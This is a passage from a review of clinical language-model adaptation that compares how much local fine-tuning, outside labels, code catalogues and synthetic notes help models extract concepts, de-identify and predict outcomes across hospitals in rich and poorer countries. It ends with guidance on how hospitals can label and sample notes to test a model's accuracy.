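Other evidence suggests that continued pretraining has a small effect once a model is also trained on labelled examples. In *CardioLM*, Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining seven BERT-type models, each for a different European language, on medical text with an emphasis on cardiology. They then fine-tuned models to extract diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs from 508 case reports.

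Pseudo-perplexity measures how well a model predicts hidden words. It is 1 for perfect predictions and higher when predictions are worse. On Czech cardiology records, continued pretraining cut it from 56 to 7, but exact-match F1 rose only from 0.68 to 0.70. Across all languages and types of concept, F1 changed by at most 4 points. The gains were largest where the original model had seen little medical text. F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.69 in Swedish but stayed at 0.73 in Spanish, where the starting model had already been trained on biomedical text.

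Only the Dutch model is known to have been trained on a hospital's own notes. It scored 0.65, and another Dutch model scored 0.63, but it wasn't built from that other model, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the hospital notes. The test also used translated case reports, which contain little of the shorthand the model could have learned from local notes.

Lange, Adel and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *CLIN-X*. Continued pretraining on Spanish medical text raised the average F1 on five Spanish tasks from 83.9 to 85.4 out of 100, and took less than a day on eight graphics processors. A hospital with millions of notes and no labels could try this at little risk, but would probably gain only a point or two in extraction.

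### How many labelled notes are enough

Lange and colleagues also varied the number of labelled sentences. They compared a model fine-tuned only on i2b2 2010 with one fine-tuned first on similar labels from i2b2 2012, another collection from the same series of competitions, and then on i2b2 2010. The numbers of notes in the table are estimates based on an average of 97 sentences per training note.

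| Labelled i2b2 2010 sentences | Roughly equal to | F1, i2b2 2010 only | F1, i2b2 2012 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3 notes | 0.654 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 5 notes | 0.750 | 0.863 |
| 1,000 | 10 notes | 0.826 | 0.869 |
| 2,500 | 26 notes | 0.855 | 0.885 |
| 7,500 | 77 notes | 0.885 | 0.893 |
| 16,487 | 170 notes | 0.891 | 0.897 |

With both kinds of training, a model given three labelled notes did better than one trained on ten labelled notes alone. Labelling more than 26 notes added very little, since 26 already brought the model within about a point of its result with all 170. The collections are closely related, so a hospital in another country would probably gain less from starting with American labels.

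The 120 Pakistani training notes contain as many tokens as nearly 2,900 i2b2 sentences. If F1 rose with more Pakistani notes as it did with more i2b2 sentences, several times as many notes would have raised it by about 3 points, so the small training set may account for some of the loss that local fine-tuning did not recover.

Outside labels can also make a model worse. Trained on 250 Spanish sentences, a model that had first learned to find mentions of tumours scored 7 points lower on drugs and other chemicals than one without that earlier training. The paper's headline gain of 47 points is a poor guide for hospitals, because it came from two tasks on the same Spanish collection, and no hospital could expect to find outside labels that suit its own notes so well.

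The curves are similar for removing personal details from notes (de-identification). In *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020) trained a model on one American collection, and it found about 93% of people's names in three others. When they added labelled names from each new collection, about 20 were enough to improve on the original model for radiology reports, which have a uniform structure. Discharge summaries needed about 80 and nursing notes about 100.

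For discharge summaries, the outside collection stopped helping after about 500 local names, and with 1,000 names recall reached 97%, the same as a fully customised model. These summaries contain about nine names each, so 1,000 names come from about 115 notes, close to the number of notes used in Pakistan.

Labelled notes from elsewhere also added little in a study at the University of Florida's health system, *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*. A model trained on a public collection had an exact-match F1 of 0.874 on Florida notes, one trained only on local notes had 0.920, and one trained on both in that order had 0.929. A hospital with plenty of its own labelled notes can therefore manage without outside ones.

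Some errors can be fixed without training. When Hartman and colleagues applied a model trained on discharge summaries to radiology reports, it found only 66% of the personal details. Nearly all of the misses were the seven-digit record number at the top of each report, and one simple rule raised recall to 99%. On nursing notes, most of the details another model missed were places, typically hospital units such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). A hospital should read a few dozen of the model's mistakes before paying clinicians to label anything.

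### Four hospitals in New York

Training a model to predict an outcome takes far more notes than training it to mark phrases, because a discharge summary contains dozens of phrases to label but provides only one example of whether a patient came back. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024), Rahman, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model, ClinicLLM, to predict readmission within 30 days from doctors' admission notes. At the two largest of four hospitals in one New York health system, accuracy rose fastest between 100 and 1,000 training notes and kept improving, more slowly, beyond 10,000.

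The study compared one model trained on notes from all four hospitals with a separate model for each hospital. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a patient who was readmitted above one who wasn't. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The test patients were new and came from the six months after the training period.

| Hospital | Local training notes | AUC, trained on all four | AUC, trained on local notes only | Change in points |
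|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.60% | 73.95% | −0.65 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.04% | 73.22% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.90% | 71.57% | +1.67 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.20% | 57.21% | +6.01 |

The paper reports the changes as percentages of the starting score, from −0.87% at the largest hospital to 11.74% at the smallest. The shared model had already trained on notes from all four hospitals, so the experiment tests whether a hospital does better with its own model than with a shared one, not how much fine-tuning recovers at a new hospital. At the two large hospitals, the choice made almost no difference.

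At Hospital 4, local training raised the model's AUC substantially from chance level, but the gain is uncertain and the new AUC is still too low to be of much use. The shared model had scored 70.9% there on patients from the training period, so something may have changed at the hospital afterwards, or the later test set may have been small enough for chance to affect the result. The table of results has no uncertainty intervals. Local training brought predicted probabilities closer to actual readmission rates at three of the four hospitals. At Hospital 3, the average gap fell from 0.27 to 0.08.

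To improve accuracy at the two small hospitals, Rahman and colleagues also trained on more than 100,000 of the most similar notes from the other hospitals for each one, but AUC fell by 2.0 points at Hospital 3 and 1.2 at Hospital 4. Unfamiliar wording was not the problem at Hospital 4, because the model's pretraining had included notes from all four hospitals and it predicted hidden words about equally well in each. As in the cardiology experiment, predicting a hospital's wording well did not make the model accurate at the task.

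### Public code lists instead of hospital notes

A model may also fail because it lacks knowledge that is the same everywhere, in which case the extra training data need not be local. Lenz and colleagues tested this on German tumour diagnoses, which hospitals must code using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). They turned official code catalogues into 518,116 questions and answers, such as "What is the ICD-10 code for [diagnosis]?", and fine-tuned eight open-weight models on them without using any hospital text.

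The main test used 2,024 short descriptions from the cancer centre in Mainz. The models gave the exact code for 1% to 24% of them before fine-tuning and 41% to 58% afterwards. By comparison, putting five examples in the prompt raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Two reviewers checked a sample and found that only about 70% of the descriptions contained enough information for an exact code. "Renal tumour of the right kidney", for instance, does not specify whether the tumour is malignant.

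The gain was even larger on 87 descriptions from a hospital in Erlangen, none of them identical to a catalogue entry used in training. Accuracy rose from 1–34% to 63–86%, depending on the model. The Erlangen set is small and almost entirely about head and neck cancer, so the level of accuracy means little. But the team chose the best version of each model by its score in Mainz, not Erlangen, so the improvement is a fair test of whether the gains carry over to another hospital.

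Hospital data are still useful. Some of the remaining errors involved unusual abbreviations that no catalogue lists, such as "PECA" for squamous cell carcinoma. Lenz and colleagues also cite an Austrian study in which a database of coded diagnoses from ten hospitals gave F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.55 and 0.61 for catalogue entries alone. The hospital diagnoses raised F1 by 26 to 31 points, although data pooled from ten hospitals are not the same as local data.

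Catalogues help with coding because a given tumour has the same code in Mainz and Erlangen, but there is no similar list for where a phrase starts and ends or what "BD" means in a particular clinic.

### The costs

None of these studies reports how many hours the labelling took. If a clinician needs ten minutes per note, 120 notes take 20 hours, and having a second clinician label them independently takes another 20. Software can shorten this by suggesting labels for annotators to accept or correct, an approach the Med7 and MedCAT teams used, but a tired annotator may accept a suggestion that is slightly wrong. Labels collected this way are fine for training, but testing on them may overstate the model's accuracy.

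Another option is to write rules that label real notes automatically. In *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling using regular expression rules*, researchers at a Korean hospital used 51 search patterns to label radiology reports, then fine-tuned BERT-type models on the labeled reports. The paper reports that adding a small number of other notes greatly improved results on those notes. But the models also learned the rules' mistakes, and precision was low for some categories until the team corrected labels by hand.

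Computing time depends mostly on the size of the model. The Pakistani team adapted each of its BERT models in under six hours on one rented processor. Lenz and colleagues needed 86 hours for a model with 14 billion parameters and 508 hours on two processors for Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the Llama training was unnecessary, since the model gave its best results in Mainz after the first of five passes through the data. A hospital with a few hundred notes would also have far less to process.

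Local training can reduce accuracy elsewhere, as the poor scores of the locally tuned Pakistani models on American notes suggest. This matters to a hospital group that wants one model for all its sites, but not to a hospital that uses the model only on its own notes. Danu and colleagues describe two remedies for the same problem in continued pretraining, averaging the weights of the old and new models or mixing some of the older text into the new training data. Mixing need not reduce local accuracy much. Hartman and colleagues got roughly the same recall on new notes whether they mixed outside and local examples or used them one after the other. Low-rank adaptation is a simpler remedy, because removing BA restores the original model exactly. A hospital group could keep one large model and a small add-on for each site.

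Training on patient records also creates a privacy risk. A generative model can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them later, including a patient's name. The risk is lower for a model that outputs only labels. Removing personal details before training helps, but the removal is never complete. The discharge summaries in Hartman and colleagues' study contain about 41 such details each, most of them dates, so removal with a recall of 97% would leave about one per note. Keeping the tuned model inside the hospital is safest, but then other hospitals can't benefit from it. Lenz and colleagues could publish their model because it wasn't trained on any patient's text.

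A hospital may have to repeat the fine-tuning as its notes and patients change. ClinicLLM's overall AUC was 76.9% on notes from the training period and 73.6% on later notes. The gap may overstate the effect of time, because the test set from the training period could include patients whose other notes were in the training data.

### Synthetic notes and federated training

Synthetic notes are invented records, usually written by a language model. They don't describe real patients, and the program that writes them can also label them. But it can't reproduce a hospital's own abbreviations if it has never seen that hospital's notes, and training it on those notes reintroduces the privacy risk of using real records.

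A model can also learn the wrong patterns from invented text. One collection of notes in Hartman and colleagues' study had random strings such as "DALEJESC, OIE" in place of real names. A model trained on it found only 54% to 79% of the names in four other sets of notes, while a model trained on a collection with realistic substitutes found 92% to 96%. Synthetic examples work better where the correct answer doesn't depend on local habits, as with the German code catalogues. Generated questions also helped a little in the *CliniQG4QA* experiment, but those questions were about real notes.

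In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own notes and sends back only the changed weights. A central computer then averages them, usually in proportion to the number of notes:

W = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × Wₖ

where nₖ is the number of notes at hospital k, N is the total, and Wₖ is that hospital's version of the weights. The hospitals repeat this many times. With low-rank adaptation, they need to send only the small matrices.

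The aim is to match a model trained on all the notes together, but the New York results suggest that even such a model can do little for a small hospital. Hospital 4 supplied 2% of the training notes, so it would have a weight of 2% in the average. The model trained on all the notes did no better than guessing there. A small hospital that joins such a scheme may therefore still need to fine-tune the shared model on its own notes.

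The London trusts used a simpler arrangement. King's trained a model and passed it on, and each of the other two trusts adapted its own copy. No patient records left any of the three trusts. The mental health trust scored within 0.2 points of King's with fewer than half as many labelled examples.

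## Evidence from hospitals in the Global South

Studies from India, Thailand and Brazil support the Pakistani study's lesson that a model fine-tuned on a few dozen to a few hundred local notes can do well on that hospital's records. They are less useful for showing whether models lose more accuracy in poorer countries than in rich ones, because only the Indian study also tested its models on American notes with comparable labels. In that study, one model lost only 1 point more on the Indian notes than on a second set of American notes, while another lost 25 points more.

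### Five collections of patient notes

*Generation and De-Identification of Indian Clinical Discharge Summaries using LLMs* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies de-identification on 99 discharge summaries from a postgraduate medical institute in Lucknow. De-identification uses the same kind of labels and scores as concept extraction, but the items are names, dates and addresses instead of medical concepts.

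Two studies come from Thailand. In *Ontology-Based Medication Named Entity Recognition Using Pretrained Transformer Models*, Isaradech, Sirikul and colleagues (2026) extracted drugs, doses and timings from 90 discharge summaries at a university hospital in Chiang Mai. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) prompted four large language models to mark findings, laboratory tests, procedures and drugs in outpatient documents.

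The Brazilian study *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language* (de Almeida, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of notes from more than twelve specialties and a private one from a cancer centre in the south of the country. The table gives F1 scores, which are not comparable between rows because the tasks differ.

| Source and language | Notes | Without local training | With local training | American notes, comparable labels |
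|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucknow, English | 99 | RoBERTa trained on American notes, 0.80 | The same model, 0.98 | Yes |
| Chiang Mai, Thai and English | 90 | ChatGPT, about 0.79 | ClinicalBERT, 0.97 | No |
| Thai outpatient clinics, Thai and English | 220 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.73 | – | No |
| Brazilian public collection, Portuguese | 1,000 | GPT-5, 0.69 | mmBERT, 0.76 | No |
| Brazilian cancer centre, Portuguese | 500 | – | mmBERT, 0.77 | No |

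ClinicalBERT's overall F1 of 0.97 in Chiang Mai is probably too high. An overall F1 that counts every marked item must lie between the lowest and highest scores for the separate types of item. ClinicalBERT's range from 0.69 for units to 0.93 for numbers, so its overall score can't be 0.97 unless it includes something else, perhaps the ordinary words between the items. ThaiBERT, a model pretrained on Thai text, also scored 0.97 overall, but no higher than 0.90 on any type and only 0.40 on dosage forms such as "tablet". The separate scores are a better guide, though they come from only ten test notes.

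The ChatGPT figure comes from the same team's earlier test on the hospital's prescriptions, in which ChatGPT had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.75. The team was most worried that ChatGPT found only 66% of the instructions for taking a drug.

In Brazil, mmBERT, a small multilingual model, scored 7 points higher than GPT-5, but this lead is uncertain. De Almeida and colleagues report mmBERT's F1 at whichever probability cut-off made it highest, and they made no such adjustment for GPT-5. mmBERT's score also depended on how they divided the public collection, averaging 0.69 with a random split and 0.76 when they spread the rare labels evenly over the training and test notes. That difference is as large as the lead over GPT-5, and as large as some losses between hospitals.

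After fine-tuning on about 300 notes from the Brazilian cancer centre, mmBERT scored 0.772 on the breast cancer notes, almost the same as BioBERTpt (0.773), even though only BioBERTpt had been pretrained on 2 million Brazilian clinical notes. On the public notes, mmBERT scored 7 points higher. mmBERT is newer and was trained on far more text, so these results don't show that local notes are useless in pretraining. But the breast cancer result suggests that foreign pretraining doesn't leave a model at a lasting disadvantage.

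### Brand names, shorthand and mixed languages

One prescription from Chiang Mai begins "fluimucil (100) 1", continues with the Thai words for "sachet" and "mix with water", and ends "po bid". Fluimucil is a brand of acetylcysteine, which loosens mucus. The 100 means 100 milligrams, and the doctor left out the unit because this drug has no other. "Po bid" means by mouth, twice a day. Another reads "Amlo (5) 1*1 po pc", or 5 mg of the blood pressure drug amlodipine once a day after meals.

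Isaradech and colleagues found that ClinicalBERT, an English-language model, beat ThaiBERT by 17 points on drug names. They explain that doctors use Thai mostly for instructions and connecting text, and usually write drug names, routes and dosing abbreviations in English or Latin. ClinicalBERT can use the English words even though it can't read the Thai ones around them. American doctors also write "po" and "bid", so a model trained on their notes will have seen both many times.

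The outpatient documents contain more Thai, about 46% of the text in a typical document, and more wording that depends on local habits. When a Thai doctor writes that a patient can lie flat, it means the patient does not get breathless lying down, which is a useful sign in heart failure. The models sometimes labelled the phrase as an event or a body position. A literal translation would not have helped, because the medical meaning comes from convention.

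Tangchitnob and colleagues also asked the models to link each item to a code in SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of medical terms. Gemini's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.45 when the code also had to be correct. One cause was that SNOMED CT had no specific code for some local herbal medicines, so lingzhi, a medicinal mushroom, was coded as "mushroom". Local training can't fix this, because the vocabulary doesn't contain the right code. But not all the gaps were specific to Thailand. SNOMED CT also lacked a specific code for the croup score, a measure of a common childhood illness.

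Commercial de-identification software mislabelled Indian names and addresses in the Lucknow notes. It labelled "B/O Kanav Viswanathan", which means the baby of Kanav Viswanathan, as a place, and labelled the places "Subramaniam Chowk" and "Yohannan Nagar" as people. It also missed patient numbers that began with "CRNO". Amazon's de-identification service had an F1 of 0.37 on these notes, and Google's had 0.47.

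Singh and colleagues suggest that these services had been trained on non-Indian data, which may partly explain their low scores. But the services also mistook the antibiotic meropenem and the "Jaffe" in the name of a standard kidney test for people, and they could make the same mistakes in an American hospital. The team did not test them on American notes, so the low scores are only weak evidence of geographic bias, though they are still a good reason not to use the services in Lucknow.

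A different mix of diseases may also reduce accuracy, though the mix depends on the hospital as much as the country. The most common diagnoses in the Thai outpatient documents were circulatory diseases, followed by unexplained symptoms and then endocrine and metabolic diseases, which include diabetes. A clinic in Ohio might have much the same list. The mix of diseases at a Pakistani cancer network differs more from that clinic's than the mix at many American hospitals does.

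All five collections consist of digital text. A hospital with paper records would first have to scan or retype them, and mistakes in doing so would lower a model's score. The hospitals that can take part in such studies are also unusual. They include a university hospital, a postgraduate institute and a private cancer centre, all with digital notes and researchers to study them. Their results may not apply to a rural clinic in the same country, where patients are poorer and the records probably worse.

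### Lucknow and two sets of Boston notes

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on de-identification datasets from 2006 and 2014, part of the same American series as i2b2 2010. They converted all the labels to a common list of eight types of personal detail plus "other".

They also needed local training data, but a model trained on 69 real summaries overfitted (it learned those notes too closely to work well on others). So they replaced the personal details in 79 summaries with fake ones and gave each summary as an example to Llama 3 8B, which wrote new ones in the same style, already labelled. After people removed the bad ones, 1,043 synthetic summaries remained. The other 20 real summaries formed the Lucknow test set.

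| Training notes | Test: American, 2006 | Test: American, 2014 | Test: Lucknow |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2006 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| American, 2014 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Both American collections | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic, modelled on Lucknow | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Both American collections and all synthetic notes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The synthetic notes recovered all 18 points that the 2014 model had lost in Lucknow, and one model can serve both countries if it trains on notes from both (last row). The synthetic notes in that row include another 1,596 modelled on the American 2006 collection. But names and dates are an easy case for synthetic text, since the invented patient's treatment doesn't have to make sense. One of two physicians who reviewed a sample found errors in diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, although some of these were in summaries he took to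 be real.

The second row is weaker evidence against geographic bias than it looks. The 2014 model did about as badly on other American notes as on Indian ones, but both American collections come from the same Boston hospital group, Partners HealthCare, according to *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems* (2021). Moving to a new hospital group therefore can't explain the 17-point fall between them. Some of the fall comes from different labelling rules. The 2014 model scored 0.99 on ages in its own collection and 0.02 in the 2006 one, as one would expect if the two sets of annotators had disagreed about which ages to mark.

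The loss was also larger on the most local details than in the overall score. Dates are much the same everywhere, and the 2014 model scored 0.97 on them in Lucknow. Its score on hospital names fell from 0.87 in the older Boston notes to 0.36 in Lucknow, and its score on contact details fell from 0.73 to 0.20. If each type of detail counts equally and ages are left out, its average fell from 0.83 in the older Boston notes to 0.66 in Lucknow, a further drop of 17 points.

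This is the study's best evidence for a loss of accuracy specific to India, but it is still weak. The test used only 20 notes, each labelled by one person, and a computer program had invented the names and numbers in them. If the program's telephone numbers or hospital names looked odd, the American-trained model would have missed them for a reason unrelated to India.

### Patients' questions and nurses' vignettes

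Two other studies from the Global South are relevant, but neither used patient records. For *Intent Identification and Entity Extraction for Healthcare Queries in Indic Languages*, Mullick, Mondal and colleagues (2023) collected questions that patients in India had asked doctors at local hospitals. The set had 100 questions in each of seven languages: English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati. They used it to test models trained on questions from WebMD, an American health website, and 1mg, an Indian one. The models had to classify each question as about a disease, a drug, a treatment or something else, and to mark the diseases, drugs and treatments it named.

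Mullick and colleagues recommend that developers with only English training questions translate each new question into English before giving it to the model. This is sensible for patients' questions, which are usually complete sentences, but it would be riskier for doctors' notes, because a translation program would first have to interpret entries such as "1*1" or "can lie flat". The two websites provide American and Indian text with the same labels, which most of the hospital studies lack, but only for questions from the public.

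*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five large language models, including the medical model MedGemma, with 51 Kenyan doctors, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. Nurses from three Kenyan counties wrote short clinical scenarios, or vignettes, and asked for advice. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the answers to 507 of these vignettes from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written each answer.

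The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of the eleven criteria. On agreement with medical guidelines, for example, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. OpenAI's o3 also beat the doctors on attention to regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, by 4.86 to 4.33. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the doctors, who wrote their answers by hand at a workshop and did not know the criteria. The models were also prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate.

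Mwaniki and colleagues did not include vignettes from a rich country, but ratings this close to 5 leave little room for the models to have done much better on them. Reading a hospital's notes is a different task, because a nurse who writes a vignette is trying to make the case clear to a stranger, while a doctor writes notes for colleagues who already know the abbreviations and perhaps the patient. The vignettes and answers were also in English, and Mwaniki and colleagues point out that models do worse in African languages.

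### Bias against poorer countries or an ordinary change of hospital

Hasheminasab and colleagues argue that training on data from rich countries can give models a geographic bias, in the form of assumptions about how doctors write and practise, what language they use and who their patients are. Such models may fail the people missing from the data, who often have the least access to care. Mwaniki and colleagues raise a similar concern about language, since the models are least reliable for some of the populations that could benefit most from them.

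The opposing view is that a model loses accuracy whenever it moves to a hospital with different notes, and that poorer countries stand out because they have too few labelled notes to correct the loss. Singh and colleagues lean towards this view, describing their results as a failure to generalise across institutions and treating the scarcity of Indian data as the problem to solve. The view is also consistent with the Pakistani study, in which accuracy fell in both directions, and with the losses of up to 16 points between American hospitals.

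De-identification results can be roughly compared because several teams trained models on the same Boston notes and tested them elsewhere. The Seattle figures come from *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems*. The Florida figures come from *De-identifying Australian Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2021), which cites the Florida team's results.

| Test notes | F1, trained on Boston notes | F1, trained or adapted locally | Gap in points |
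|---|---|---|---|
| University of Florida | 0.857 | 0.929 | 7 |
| University of Washington, Seattle | 0.78 | 0.91 | 13 |
| Lucknow | 0.80 | 0.98 | 18 |

Lucknow has the largest gap, but it exceeds Seattle's by only 5 points, and Seattle's exceeds Florida's by 6. The models, labels and amounts of training data also differed. A change of setting within one rich country can reduce accuracy by nearly as much. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that a model trained on Dutch hospital notes found 98.9% of personal details in such notes but only 87.0% in Dutch primary care notes.

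These figures suggest that most of the loss in Lucknow is the ordinary loss of accuracy away from the training data, with perhaps a few extra points due to Indian names and institutions. They don't show whether the same is true for medical concepts. The extra loss could be smaller for those, because a drug may have the same name in both countries when a hospital or a street does not, but it could be larger in notes that are partly in Thai or Urdu.

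A proper test would take a model trained at one rich-country hospital and try it at several others in rich and poor countries. The hospitals would supply the same type of note from the same years, and one team would label all the notes under one set of rules, with local clinicians to explain the shorthand. The researchers would also fine-tune a copy of the model at each hospital on the same number of notes, to see what score was achievable there. For each hospital h,

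loss(h) = F1 of the locally tuned model − F1 of the outside model

and the geographic penalty is the average loss at the poor-country hospitals minus the average loss at the rich-country ones. If the first view is right, the penalty should be clearly above zero. If the second is right, it should be close to zero.

One hospital on each side would not be enough, because losses vary so much among rich-country hospitals alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly

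n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

hospitals on each side, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss between hospitals. If σ is 5 points, a penalty of 5 points takes about 16 hospitals on each side, and one of 10 points takes about four. No study described here comes near the first number.

It would also help to test a model trained in Lahore and one trained in Boston on notes from Lucknow. If the Lahore model did better, that would suggest that notes from hospitals in poorer countries, or at least in South Asia, share features that American notes lack. If it did no better, a large collection of South Asian notes would help less than hoped.

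Even if a model lost the same amount of accuracy at a hospital in Lucknow as at one in Seattle, the outcome would not be fair, because the Seattle hospital could probably repair the loss sooner. The major public collections of notes come from American hospitals, so an American hospital has a better chance of finding labelled notes that resemble its own. Dutch and Japanese hospitals can't rely on American notes either, but they can usually better afford to make their own.

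### Who labels, stores and controls the notes

The labellers have to know local practice. In Chiang Mai, two from a team of three general physicians labelled each summary. At the Brazilian cancer centre, five medical students labelled the notes and settled disagreements in meetings supervised by a doctor. Students are cheaper than physicians and can label items as clear-cut as a hormone receptor result. They may be less reliable on a phrase like "can lie flat", which takes some time on the wards to understand.

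Hospitals that use small models can store and process the notes on modest equipment. De Almeida and colleagues ran all their BERT models on one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. To protect patients' privacy, they didn't send the private breast cancer notes to GPT-5 or Gemini. GPT-5 was also expensive, costing $84 per thousand public notes at a medium level of reasoning.

With larger models, keeping records private can reduce accuracy. In the Thai outpatient study, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 70% of the items, cost $0.035 per document, and took about six minutes to extract and code everything. MedGemma, which the team ran on its own machines, had no per-document fee, but it found only 47% of the items and took twelve minutes.

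Both the law and ethics committees limit what hospitals can do with patient notes. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 makes organisations legally accountable for the patient data they process. Singh and colleagues needed a review board's approval to use the Lucknow summaries, so they generated the local synthetic notes with models on their own secure computers. Indian hospitals can't share notes until de-identification is reliable, which makes it hard for developers to get the notes they need to improve it.

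Synthetic notes can partly replace real ones. The Dutch project also trained a model entirely on synthetic text. That model found 96.1% of personal details in real hospital notes, less than 3 points below the model trained on hospital notes. On primary care notes it found 90.3%, more than the model trained on hospital notes. *Synthetic Indian Clinical Notes for Natural Language Processing Research* (Aman, 2026) provides 10,000 notes that a program assembled from templates. Anyone can use them without risk to a patient, but they contain only the kinds of wording their author thought to include, so a good score on them would not show that a model works in an Indian hospital.

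Real notes from these hospitals exist, but outsiders often can't use them. About a decade ago, Ramanan, Radhakrishna and colleagues labelled 250 summaries from an intensive care unit (*Dense Annotation of Free-Text Critical Care Discharge Summaries from an Indian Hospital*). Comparing the Boston intensive care notes with these summaries would be much fairer than comparing them with cancer clinic notes from Pakistan. The Chiang Mai summaries are on a secure server that only the research team can use. Researchers could still compare countries without moving any records by sending the model and the labelling rules to each hospital and collecting only the scores.

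## Testing a model on a hospital's own notes

A model's published scores are a poor guide to its accuracy at a particular hospital, so the hospital has to label some of its own notes and compare the model's output with the labels. A few dozen notes are enough to estimate overall accuracy reasonably well, but not to measure how often the model misses something rare and dangerous. Hospitals that already use language models have published much more about how often staff use them than about how often the answers are wrong.

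### Choosing and labelling the notes

The test notes should be a random sample of what the model will process, with a fixed number from each type of note and each department. A simple random sample of 100 notes might include only two from psychiatry. But fixed numbers distort the overall score, so the hospital has to weight the results to match its records. Suppose discharge summaries supply half of the concepts in the sample but only 10% of those in the hospital's records, and clinic notes supply the rest. If recall is 0.90 on the summaries and 0.75 on the clinic notes, recall on the sample is 0.825, but recall across the hospital's records would be 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.765.

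The labelling rules should settle doubtful cases before labelling starts, such as whether "mild" is part of the problem and whether a drug counts if the patient stopped taking it last year. Two clinicians can then label the same 20 or 30 notes separately, compare results and rewrite the rules where their labels differ.

The share of tokens on which they agree is as misleading as plain accuracy. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes an alternative that ignores the tokens neither person marked:

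positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Positive agreement is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of tokens both clinicians marked, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them marked. If both mark 800 of 10,000 tokens, one marks another 150 and the other another 50, they agree on 98% of tokens, but their positive agreement is 1,600/1,800, or 0.89. This equals the F1 score of one clinician's labels measured against the other's. A model with an F1 score of 0.88 against either clinician therefore agrees with that clinician about as closely as the other clinician does.

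The hospital should set the test notes aside before anyone adjusts the model or rewrites its prompt. If a team changes the prompt to prevent mistakes it saw on the test notes, it needs new test notes.

All of a patient's notes should go in the same set, either training or test. Anglin recommends splitting by person if the model will process texts from people outside the labelled collection, since it can learn habits of expression that won't help with anyone new. If it will only process texts from people in the collection, such a split may be unnecessary. A doctor's notes can therefore appear in both sets if the model will only process notes by the same doctors. If the hospital plans to extend the model to another department, it should keep that department's notes out of training.

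### Deciding which errors matter

An overall F1 score gives a missed adverse drug event the same weight as a missed "tablet". Missing "tablet" rarely matters, but missing an adverse drug event could lead a doctor to prescribe the drug again. If 15 of the 1,000 labelled items in a test set are adverse drug events, a model that misses ten of them loses only 1 percentage point of overall recall. The hospital therefore needs precision and recall for each label, and minimum scores for the labels that affect safety. It might accept very few missed drug reactions, but many false alarms if a pharmacist checks each one.

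In generated text, one wrong word can be a serious error. Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient whose doctor had decided to stop tacrolimus, which suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The AI system that drafted the note wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Changes in certainty also matter, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy".

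The result also depends on whether the hospital scores single items or whole patients. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system on 277 patients in north-west England. The system recognised every patient who had a medication problem (100% sensitivity), but it identified all the problems and the right remedies for only 46.9% of patients. The study deliberately included patients with a wide range of complexity, so neither figure is an average for the region.

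Clinicians can grade errors by the harm they might cause, although they will not always agree. In a pilot of automatically drafted discharge summaries, Stanford University (2026) reports omissions in 25% of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Physicians rated 88 unedited summaries harmless and 21 capable of mild harm. One physician rated another summary likely to cause moderate harm because it did not mention that a course of antibiotics was already complete, but independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk.

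### How many notes are enough

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A hospital labels 60 notes with 50 concepts each, or 3,000 concepts, and the model finds 80% of them. If each concept were an independent trial, the 95% margin of error on recall would be

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 3,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 points either way. But concepts in the same note are not independent. A model that can't read one doctor's shorthand will miss several items in that doctor's note and perhaps none in the next. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this clustering. It is the share of the variation in the model's success that comes from differences between notes. With B concepts per note, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect:

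design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 49 = 3.45. The 3,000 concepts then carry as much information as about 870 independent ones (3,000 / 3.45), and the margin grows to 2.7 points. If ρ were 0.20, the effective number would be 278 and the margin 4.7 points.

Labelling more notes helps much more than labelling more concepts in each one. The table keeps recall at 0.80 and ρ at 0.05.

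| Notes | Concepts labelled per note | Total concepts | Effective number | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 1,500 | 682 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 870 | 2.7 |
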